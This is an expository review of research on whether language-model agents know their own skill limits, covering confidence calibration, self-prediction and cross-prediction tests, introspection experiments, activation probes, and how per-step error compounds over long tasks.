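The coding agent repairs only 3 out of 20 concurrency bugs, and what it lacks is a skill.

A skill limit is a low success rate across a whole type of task. The agent's ability at tasks of type s is

A(s) = average of P(success on t) over tasks t of type s

The agent knows its limit if it has usable information that A(s) is low, or lower than for other types of task.

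An AI system's confidence in a single repair doesn't show how often it succeeds at that kind of repair. Suppose it gives itself a 40% chance of fixing a certain concurrency bug. This could be a hard bug of a kind it usually fixes, or an easy one of a kind it usually fails to fix. The developer should keep sending it concurrency bugs only if it usually fixes them, and can't determine that from the 40% alone.

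One outcome isn't enough to show whether an agent fails at a skill, and even twenty leave a lot of doubt. An agent that has succeeded at 3 of 20 repairs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38% (the 95% confidence interval).

The agent also has to group its tasks. One repair might involve concurrency, an old version of Python and a program with no comments, and the agent might be weak at only one of these. If it grouped its results by programming language, its weakness at concurrency might not show up in the average.

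### Averaging one's own confidence

An agent that never learns whether its repairs worked could use its confidence in place of the outcomes. After n tasks of type s, with confidence c₁ to cₙ, its estimate of its ability would be

Â(s) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

If an agent's confidence is well calibrated for a type of task, its average confidence on those tasks will be close to its true success rate. If its confidence is 20 percentage points too high on every type, it will overrate all its skills but still rank them correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the error differs between types, for example when the agent is most overconfident about the tasks it does worst.

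People seem to do something like this. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) asked 29 people to judge which of two boxes contained more dots. Each block of 24 trials mixed two versions of the task, marked by different colours. Each version was either easy (people were right 85% of the time) or hard (67%), and gave feedback either after every trial or not at all. At the end of the block, people chose which version should determine their bonus, so it paid to choose the one they had done better at.

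When neither version gave feedback, people still chose the easy one more often, by 28 percentage points, compared with 31 when both did. In a later experiment, 46 other people rated their confidence on each trial without feedback. The difference in average confidence between the two versions predicted which one they chose, and differences in accuracy and speed didn't improve the prediction. Rouault and colleagues didn't manipulate confidence, so something else could have driven both the ratings and the choices.

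But these people often misjudged how well they did. They rated themselves lower on versions without feedback, although they did equally well with and without it. When a hard version with feedback appeared alongside an easy version without it, they chose the hard one more often, despite having done worse at it. In an experiment with blocks of different lengths, extra trials helped people identify the easier version when both versions gave feedback, but not when neither did.

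*Formation of global self-beliefs in the human brain* (2020) found that people could form sensible estimates of this kind without feedback and without rating their confidence. In the dot experiments, however, colours told people which trials belonged together, and the coding agent has no such labels for its concurrency bugs.

Beliefs about ability can also influence confidence in single tasks. *Metacognition about the past and future* (2016) found that people's forecasts before a trial drew on their long-run performance, and tracked performance on individual trials less closely than judgments they made afterwards. Someone who has succeeded on 7 of the last 10 trials can reasonably predict a 70% chance of success on the next one without knowing anything about it. *The future of metacognition research* (2024) describes confidence in single answers and beliefs about ability as levels of a hierarchy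 that may influence each other. If so, an agent that overrates its debugging ability could be overconfident about every bug, and then treat that confidence as further evidence of its ability.

Other self-ratings may be better to average than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate each answer from 1 to 10 for confidence and six other qualities. Effort and ability ratings usually separated failures from successes better than confidence ratings did. The best rating improved on confidence by 0.07 to 0.10 in AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks, although choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. Effort was most informative on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were most informative on recall tasks, so an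 average of any one rating would be a better guide to some skills than to others.

### Forecasts for 1,140 coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well language models predict their own success at programming. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked for the probability of solving each one in a single attempt. They warned the models that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the tasks in separate conversations.

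Every model was overconfident, so all of them would have overrated their skill at short Python tasks if they had averaged their own forecasts.

Most of the models still did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models weren't generally better at this or less overconfident. The Claude family was the exception. Its overconfidence fell steadily as capability increased, and its AUROC tended to rise, although most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

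Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning so that models would make their forecasts before attempting a task. Otherwise, a model could have solved the whole task before stating a probability. A model that can think about a task without solving it might forecast better. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current models.

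### Nine offers of work

A short record of successes and failures might correct this overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues tested this on the models. In each of 512 trials, a model received nine offers, one after another, to write a piece of code. It earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code, and gained or lost nothing by declining. Earlier offers, submissions and results stayed in its context. The researchers instructed it to treat failures on accepted work as a sign of overconfidence.

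Half of the offers were for tasks the model could solve. A model that accepted every offer, or declined every offer, would therefore break even on average, while one that judged its own ability perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

The models differed greatly in how much they learned. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the work, and its profits had risen. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer than at the start. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model remained at least somewhat overconfident, and its average forecast stayed above 50%.

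The profits rose mainly because the models declined more work. Sonnet 3.5 became no better at telling which tasks it could solve. To see how declining more could be enough, let a be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per offer is

0.5a − 0.5b

Suppose a model distinguishes solvable tasks from unsolvable ones with an AUROC of about 0.76, and its threshold for accepting work is low, so that it accepts 98% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the unsolvable ones. It earns 6.5 cents per offer. If it raises its threshold until it accepts 69% of the solvable tasks and 31% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 19 cents per offer, even though its AUROC is unchanged.

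A record of nine results can teach a model to be more careful, but there is little sign here that it taught models which kinds of task they were bad at. Nine results spread over many kinds of programming may be too few to show that. The record was also incomplete, because a model that declined an offer never found out whether it would have succeeded.

The choice of tasks limits what the game can show about self-knowledge. The solvable tasks were ones that every model in the original group had solved, and the unsolvable tasks were ones that none of them had solved. (Barkan and colleagues adjusted the set slightly for two newer models.) A model could therefore have played perfectly by knowing which tasks are hard for language models in general.

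### Were the choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose almost rationally given their own forecasts and lost money because the forecasts were too high. For each level of winnings, they looked for a threshold forecast above which a model accepted work and below which it declined. These thresholds fitted nearly all of the decisions.

They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold p, a model with winnings w should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

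p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u(w) is the value of having w dollars. Suppose a model with no winnings accepts work only when its forecast is above 80%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) must be −4, so the model behaves as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good. All of the models were risk-averse in this sense. This explains how a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts could produce a large drop in the work it accepted.

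The evidence that the models are rational is weaker than it sounds. Barkan and colleagues cite the finding that every model valued more money above less, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. The consistent thresholds are better evidence, but a model that accepts almost everything will fit a low threshold whatever its forecasts are. The models also wrote each decision immediately after the forecast, so they may only have been keeping their text consistent.

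High thresholds have another possible explanation. A model that had learned to discount its own probability estimates would require an estimate of 80% before accepting a bet that breaks even at 50%, so its choices would look the same as those of a loss-averse model.

### Profiles across twenty subjects

The work-offer game contained no labels for different skills. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, asked 18 models directly how good they were at each of 20 exam subjects, from abstract algebra to business ethics. They compared these self-assessments with the models' results on multiple-choice questions.

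Their profile score is 1 minus the average absolute error across subjects:

score = 1 − (1/|D|) × Σ |p̂(d) − p*(d)|

D is the set of subjects, p̂(d) is the model's estimate of its accuracy in subject d, and p*(d) is its actual accuracy. Suppose a model answers 90% of biology questions and 50% of physics questions correctly. If it estimates 80% for biology and 70% for physics, its errors are 0.1 and 0.2 and its score is 0.85. Estimating 50% for both would score 0.8. Estimates of 50% and 10% would get the difference between the subjects right but score only 0.6, because both are 40 points too low.

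The unaided profiles, which the models gave without seeing any results, beat a constant guess of 0.5 for 14 of the 18 models. The table shows a selection, along with scores after the models had read a history of 50 questions with feedback. The last column is the average error of the unaided profile, where a negative number means the model underrated itself.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Constant 0.5 | Unaided profile | Profile after history | Average error |
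|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 0.542 | 0.904 | 0.568 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 0.570 | 0.858 | 0.844 | −0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 0.563 | 0.771 | 0.753 | −0.19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94.2% | 0.557 | 0.608 | 0.473 | −0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | 0.562 | 0.316 | 0.414 | −0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | 0.740 | 0.670 | 0.732 | +0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 0.745 | 0.677 | 0.638 | +0.20 |

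Beating a constant 0.5 is easy for a strong model. If it answers over 90% of questions correctly, it only has to know that it is good at exams. To know which skills it fails at, it has to get the differences between subjects right, and most of the models didn't. Yin and colleagues also measured the error that remains after removing the overall level. By their figures, only five of the 18 profiles came closer to the true pattern of strengths and weaknesses than a flat profile, which gives every subject the same estimate. One tied with the flat profile and twelve did worse. (A profile can lose to a flat one by exaggerating real differences, so some of the twelve may still have ranked the subjects fairly well.)

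### A good signal and a bad profile

DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated itself at about 25% on average, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Perhaps it assumed it knew nothing because it had no results to go on. When Yin and colleagues asked it about ten categories of another exam, it estimated 86% on average and scored 86%. Its low self-ratings therefore don't reflect a stable belief that it is bad at exams.

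Its confidence in individual answers was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.047. The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, so it could have estimated its overall accuracy to within five points by averaging its confidence. The profile it stated was instead 68 points too low.

Mistral-7B had the opposite problem. Its confidence was near the maximum on nearly every answer, but most of its answers were wrong. Averaging that confidence would have produced an estimate close to perfect, whereas its unaided profile was only 20 points too high. Averaging would have greatly helped the other model, but only actual results could show which of the two it would help.

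### Learning from unreliable feedback

Reading the 50-question history made most profiles worse. Fifteen of the 18 models scored lower with it than without it.

The feedback in these histories came from a simulated user with expertise in three of the 20 subjects. The user had instructions to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones in those three, but in other subjects it might accept a wrong answer or just ask for more detail. For example, when Qwen-Plus gave a wrong answer about how many Americans value a free press, the user thanked it for the information. A simple rule-based program found a clear verdict on only 5% to 16% of each model's answers, although a better one found more.

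The test was also harder than it looks, because Yin and colleagues compared each profile with the model's accuracy in that session, and 50 questions spread over 20 subjects leave only two or three per subject. Suppose a model knows that its long-run accuracy in astronomy is exactly 90%. If the session contains two astronomy questions, its accuracy on them will be 0%, 50% or 100%, and its estimate will be off by 16 points on average. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its skills could therefore have scored only about 0.84 on such subjects.

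When Yin and colleagues gave the models their actual accuracy in each subject, all 18 repeated the figures exactly, which shows only that they can copy a table. In a harder test, three models received a history of about 400 questions, with every answer accurately marked right or wrong, and had to work out the percentages themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.995, GPT-5.5 scored 0.989 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.835. Given this record, the model that had underrated itself most severely produced an almost perfect profile.

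Wrong verdicts do more damage than one might expect. If a fraction f of the verdicts is wrong, whatever the answer, a model with accuracy p will appear to have an accuracy of

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

With p at 93% and f at 30%, this is only 67%. When Yin and colleagues flipped 30% of the verdicts, GPT-5.5's score fell to 0.715, almost the same as the 0.718 from counting the verdicts. The model seems to have treated the flipped verdicts as correct. Given f, it could have solved the equation for p and recovered the right answer.

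An accurate record of past results may still be a poor guide to future ones. Yin and colleagues recorded six small Qwen models' results on four questions per subject and tried to predict their results on the next four. A separate success rate for each subject beat the model's overall success rate in only two of the six cases. The models' own unaided profiles beat it in one. With four results per subject, the differences between subjects are mostly luck. A common remedy is to pull small samples towards a default, for example by estimating

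Â(s) = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

For the coding agent's 3 repairs out of 20, this gives 18% instead of 15%. For a type of bug it has attempted twice and never fixed, it gives 25% instead of 0%.

### Tasks that need two skills

Even if an agent knows exactly how often it succeeds at each skill, it can't work out from those rates alone how often it will succeed at tasks that combine them. Suppose an agent fixes 85% of file-handling faults and 15% of concurrency bugs, and a repair requires fixing one of each. If success at one is independent of success at the other, the agent's chance of completing the repair is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13%. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 15%. An agent that averaged its two success rates would expect 50%.

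*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of prediction, using 112 tasks that each combine two of eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and language. The tasks covered all 28 possible pairs. Before each task, a model rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that it would answer correctly. Wang reports that the average confidence of all 16 models was above 73%, but each answered fewer than 54% of the tasks correctly.

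That gap of at least 19 points is the clearest result. Wang's main measure is harder to interpret. It is the absolute error of a model's forecast for a combined task minus the error for one of the domains alone. Scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.758, which Wang presents as universal failure. But if a model attempts each task once, the outcome is either 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% has an error of 0.5 on every task. Much of the score could come from this effect.

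Wang's evidence on single domains is weaker. Wang put 5,000 questions to the models in five ways, one of which let a model bet 1 to 10 points on its answer. Wang concludes that models know their relative strengths better than chance but are overconfident in every case. However, Wang measures overconfidence as the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it answers freely, neither of which measures confidence. Treating the bets as probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that thinks it is more likely right than wrong should bet all 10 points.

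Another of Wang's tests used tasks that depended on a domain without naming it. In 11 models, the correlation between accuracy in the hidden domain and confidence on the task had an absolute value between 0.02 and 0.18. This suggests that models have trouble recognising which of their skills a task requires, although the correlation may also be low because accuracy in a domain is a weak guide to performance on a single task.

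MIRROR is the work of a single independent researcher, and its reporting has gaps, such as a breakdown by model for the combined tasks that lists only 12 of the 16 models. Its finding that models are overconfident about combined tasks agrees with what Barkan and colleagues found for programming, but it needs replication before anyone relies on the figures.

### What only outcomes can reveal

Suppose the coding agent's confidence averages 85% on file-handling faults and 60% on concurrency bugs. These averages correctly show that concurrency is the weaker skill, and a developer with no other information could reasonably act on that. But the agent fixes only 15% of concurrency bugs, so its confidence there is 45 points too high. The developer could find this error by checking the outcomes of twenty attempted fixes, but not by averaging more forecasts, because every forecast contains it.

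A model's confidence sometimes gives no sign of a failure. In one of the tests by Yin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that it would get 80% of word-sorting problems right, but it was marked wrong on all 15. It made no mistakes on seven of the other nine types of problem, so it may have failed at word sorting because it wrote its answers in a form that the marking program didn't accept. In that case, it could have been right to be confident in its sorting, and only the marks would show that something was wrong.

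An agent without a track record could estimate its skill by imagining tasks. Before accepting a month of concurrency work, it could invent ten typical bugs and average its confidence in fixing them. This would let it assess work it hasn't seen yet, but the errors in its confidence would carry over into the estimate, which would also depend on whether the invented bugs were as hard as the real ones.

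A record has the opposite weakness, because it gives the same 15% for every concurrency bug. The signal may be able to pick out the few that the agent can fix. Suppose the agent had more than 60% confidence in 8 of the 20 bugs and fixed 3 of those, but fixed none of the other 12. It should then expect to fix about 38% of the bugs it feels confident about and very few of the rest. To work this out, it needs a record of how confident it was before each attempt as well as the result. (Whether it would then act on the record is a separate question, since Wang found that showing models their own scores didn't reduce their confident failures.)

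The signal matters most when the record has no suitable entry. Eight skills can combine in 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and few agents will have enough results for each. An agent that meets its first concurrency bug inside file-handling code has to start from its separate success rates for concurrency and file handling, then adjust for how hard this repair seems. The results on combined tasks suggest that its estimate will probably be too high.

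## Whether models assess themselves or AI models in general

When the coding agent gives itself a 15% chance of fixing a concurrency bug, it may be estimating how hard the bug is for anyone, including skilled human programmers. It may instead be estimating how hard the bug is for language models in general, which could share the difficulty because they learned from similar text, or for itself in particular. The agent could arrive at an accurate 15% in any of these ways.

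A simple model separates them. The log-odds of success are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For model A and task t, suppose that

log-odds of success = a(A) − d(t) + s(A, t)

Here a(A) is A's general ability, d(t) is how hard task t is for language models in general, and s(A, t) is how much better or worse A does on t than a(A) and d(t) predict. Suppose models M and N both have an ability of 1, and a bug has a difficulty of 1. If s is +1 for M and −1 for N, M will fix the bug 73% of the time and N 27% of the time. Using only its general ability and the bug's difficulty, either model would estimate its chance of success at 50%.

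Such an agent could still have a high AUROC, because it would give hard tasks lower confidence than easy ones. A good discrimination score therefore doesn't show that a model has information about itself that it lacks about other models.

### The cross-prediction test

If a model has privileged access to facts about itself, another model that learns from the same evidence should predict it less well. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, built a test on this idea:

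1. Record model A's responses to many prompts, and extract a simple property of each one, such as its second character or whether a number is even.
2. Train A to predict that property from the prompt, without writing out the response first.
3. Train model B on the same examples about A.
4. Ask both models about A's responses to new kinds of prompt.
5. Swap the two models and repeat.

If A relies only on patterns in the training examples, B should be able to find them too. Swapping the models rules out the possibility that A is just better at prediction. (Step 2 slightly changes how A behaves, so B learns from A's behaviour after that training.)

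Each model predicted itself better than the other could:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of Llama 70B | Accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 49.4% |

More training didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the new training didn't involve predictions.

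They suggest that the model simulates itself. If it is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally produce "Fuji" and then report the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

A model can't tell whether its answer is right just by predicting what the answer will be. Even if the coding agent could predict every line of its patch, it would still have to judge whether the patch works, and that depends on the program. In the closest early test of correctness, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models to estimate P(IK) and found that only a small component of it was specific to each model.

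### An advantage that comes and goes

The advantage disappeared in one of Binder and colleagues' own experiments. They trained models to predict whether Llama 70B would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, also found no advantage for self-prediction. They asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims of this kind about Qwen, then ran the same experiment with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did.

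All the trained models matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the target and saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. A capable reader could therefore infer much of what the models learned to predict.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the opposite result. Models trained to explain their own internal computations did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations, even when the other models were more capable. According to Karvonen and colleagues, that paper used the same pair of models as they did and found that models had an advantage in predicting whether removing a hint would change their own answers. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models may need more data to learn a wider range of behaviour before any private information becomes useful.

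The advantage may also be a matter of degree. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, models explained a target model better the more similar they were to it. A model may explain itself well partly because no other model is as similar to it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that an accurate self-report counts as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare meeting a weaker standard to a person learning that they have a fever from a thermometer reading taken while they slept. That person can correctly report the fever, but so could anyone else who saw the reading.

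In one experiment, four models were asked whether their own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after writing a sentence they had been told to make crazy, and "low" after a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. This is weak evidence about whether models know their own competence, because temperature changes the output probabilities after the network has computed them, so the activations behind a token contain no direct trace of it.

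Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations instead of predictions. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model then predicts the first one's judgment of a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

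The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

The outsiders' explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with the outsiders' explanations. When explaining an answer, reasoning models could also have drawn on their earlier reasoning, which outsiders couldn't see. That doesn't explain the 1.7-point advantage of the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. But unlike model B in the cross-prediction test, the outsiders hadn't studied the target's past behaviour. A model that generally gives weight to age may mention age in its explanation and use it in its next judgment, and an outsider might learn this tendency from enough examples.

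### One scale of difficulty, many thresholds

These studies mostly concern behaviour and explanations. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models directly about their competence. They gave the models questions from six benchmarks and asked them to say yes or no to whether they could answer each one. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

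Two models may rank questions the same way by difficulty and still give different answers, because one answers "yes" more readily. Moran and Whiting therefore treated each answer as a hidden level of confidence that crosses or falls short of the model's own threshold, and estimated how these levels correlated across models. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation. One scale also dominated on general knowledge and legal questions, though less strongly, but not on mathematics or scientific programming.

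A model can appear to have detailed self-knowledge when it has only a difficulty scale shared with other models and one number about itself, the highest difficulty it can handle. Suppose questions run from difficulty 1 to 100, model C can answer those up to 80, and model D can answer those up to 40. If each model says it can answer the questions up to its own limit, C will say "yes" and D will say "no" on exactly the questions that only C can answer. But if both models can answer 60 questions and not the same 60, the scale doesn't show which model to ask.

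Moran and Whiting used Kendall's τ, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to measure whether differences in confidence between two models matched differences in their success. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. The correlations disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. This suggests that a developer with two equally good agents would do little better by sending each bug to the more confident one than by choosing at random.

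Many models didn't know the one number either. How often a model said "yes" was a poor guide to how often it was right.

The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the average τ was 0.072 and didn't shrink when the models were equally accurate. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which one model had training in step-by-step reasoning and the other didn't. When asked only whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering, so their confidence was after the fact, although the researchers had asked for it in advance. Trying a short problem is a sensible way to find out whether one can solve it, but the coding agent can't use this method to decide whether to start a 200-step repair.

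Moran and Whiting also asked individual models the same question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers to predict whether the model would succeed. In six of seven comparisons, the average answer across all the models was a better predictor. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the group average had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own answers. Averaging over different models removes errors that repeated answers from one model share, so the group average could predict better even if each model had some private information. Yes-or-no answers also discard degrees of confidence, which could hide a weak signal specific to each model.

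### Choosing when to delegate

A model might act on information that it doesn't report. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with a game similar to Hampton's experiment, in which monkeys could decline a memory test. The model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then chooses whether to answer each new question itself or delegate it to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

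If a model can detect its own uncertainty, it should delegate the questions it got wrong in a separate test. Many of the 17 models did so more often than chance, but the relation was weak. After Ackerman controlled for features such as topic and question length, the highest correlation between earlier success and the choice to answer was 0.3. The choices correlated more strongly, at up to nearly 0.5, with how widely a model had spread its token probabilities across the possible answers. Newer models generally did better.

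These results show that models can act on something like an internal uncertainty signal, but not that the signal is about the particular model. Ackerman also controlled for how hard people find the questions, using human ratings for some and the models' own guesses of how many college-educated people would know the answer. None of the controls measured how hard the questions are for other language models. If the signal were specific to one model, that model's choices should follow its own token probabilities more closely than they follow another model's.

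Ackerman's other game requires more specific knowledge. A model reads a question it has answered before, is told that its answer was wrong but not what it was, and has to give a different one. The model has to know which answer to avoid, so a sense of difficulty doesn't help. Because answers can also change by chance, Ackerman compared this with a version in which the first answer had only been lost. Several recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. None of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested could explain how the GPT models did this. But different language models often make the same mistakes, so a stricter test would check whether model B can avoid model A's earlier answers equally well.

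### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered a Claude model's activations and checked whether its reports changed. He recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

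With the concept injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

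Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results don't establish introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The report must depend on internal states in a way that no one could work out from the input alone, and it must come from a representation of those states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold would meet the first condition but not the second.

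The researchers suspected that the models were detecting something unusual without recognising it as a change to their activations. To test this, they added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these prompts as injections. The models still couldn't distinguish the prompts from injections when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options.

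The researchers couldn't access the internals of the Claude models, and those models might do better. A general sense that something is unusual also can't explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept, although the injection may simply have made the model more likely to produce that word.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the models' accuracy does not show that they had access to their own activations. Similarly, probes that predict a model's success from its activations may be picking up properties of the input rather than the model's knowledge of itself.

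Their second condition is stricter than a developer needs, because a signal can give useful warnings without representing the agent. To help a developer choose between agents, the signal needs to contain information specific to the agent giving the warning.

### What activations contain and spoken confidence may leave out

Even if the negative results from spoken confidence are correct, models could still contain information about their own particular strengths. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for this information. They trained some probes to predict from a model's own activations whether it would answer a question correctly, and others to predict the same thing from the activations of another model reading the same question.

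Across all the questions, A's activations had no reliable advantage. But on about 80% of the factual questions, any two models were either both right or both wrong, so signs that B would succeed also predicted A's success. When Ashuach and colleagues scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, A's activations predicted better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was small. After they added a larger model to the comparison, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two of the factual datasets and less consistent on the third. There was no advantage in mathematics.

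This way of choosing questions puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If B's activations contain information about whether B will succeed, that information is misleading about the other model whenever the two disagree. But this disadvantage exists only if activations contain information specific to the model they come from, so it doesn't undermine the main conclusion.

The difference between subjects makes sense because the obscure facts a model has stored depend on the details of its training, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself. The advantage on factual questions also appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, as one would expect if it came from retrieving stored facts.

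These results and those of Moran and Whiting suggest that a model's activations may contain some information about which facts it can retrieve, while its stated confidence mostly follows a scale of difficulty that it shares with other models. Two findings fit this account. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probe usually predicted success on factual questions better than stated confidence did, and changing Gemma 2's familiarity signal strongly affected its refusals but barely changed whether it said it was sure.

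Models also fail to use information they have already put into words. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the text a model wrote while considering whether it could answer a question, such as the text's length and how often it used words like "maybe" and "stuck". On legal questions, this text and the question together predicted Gemini Flash's success with an AUROC of 0.79, while Gemini's own yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance.

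But the two main studies used different models, questions and measures. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on many graded answers from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Moran and Whiting asked mostly larger models for a single yes or no, with no training. Such answers could easily fail to show an advantage as small as 0.015 in AUROC, so stated confidence might still use the private information.

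Models may also have little private information to use before they begin an attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. After controlling for question difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of which questions a model would answer correctly. They still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, a difference that difficulty can't explain. That information concerns how a particular attempt is going, so it would be more useful to an agent deciding whether to continue a repair than to one deciding whether to accept it.

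A direct test would measure stated confidence and activations using the same models and questions. Researchers would find factual questions on which A and B disagree, ask each model for a percentage instead of a yes or no, and compare those percentages with probes on both models' activations. The account predicts that A's probe will predict A's success better than B's probe will, but that A's stated confidence will predict it no better than B's does. The first prediction would be wrong if a probe on some other model, perhaps a larger one, did as well as the probe on A, and the second would be wrong if A's percentages identified the questions that A could answer and B couldn't.

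Researchers could also run the cross-prediction test on correctness, by training both A and B to state the probability that A will answer each question correctly. If A did better than B on new kinds of question, A could use its private information in its reports, and the fault would lie in how developers train models to express confidence. If B did as well as A, A's activations might still contain the information, but in a form that this training hadn't taught A to report.

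## Predicting success over a long task

An AI agent could know its exact chance of getting each step right and still badly misjudge its chance of finishing the job. If each of T steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the job, then

P(task succeeds) = p^T

If each step has a probability p = 0.99 of succeeding, a 100-step repair succeeds 37% of the time. At p = 0.995, it succeeds 61% of the time. Most calibration tests would miss an error of half a percentage point in the confidence for each step, but over 100 steps it changes the forecast by 24 percentage points. A developer would have to check roughly 1,600 steps to tell the two success rates apart.

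The same formula gives the longest task an agent can finish with probability s, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, the task length H is 69 steps when the per-step accuracy p is 0.99, 138 when p is 0.995 and 693 when p is 0.999. So the more reliable an agent is, the more precisely it has to know its own reliability to predict H. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, because real agents correct some of their mistakes and their accuracy changes during a task.

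### One average, several forecasts

Even the exact average isn't enough. In every row of this table, the agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps on average.

| How the mistakes occur | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% chance at every step, with no repairs | 37% |
| 0.5% chance at the first step, rising steadily to 1.5% at the last | 37% |
| None on half of all tasks, 2% chance per step on the other half | 57% |
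| 1% chance at every step, but the agent repairs half of its mistakes | 61% |
| Always in runs of five | 82% |

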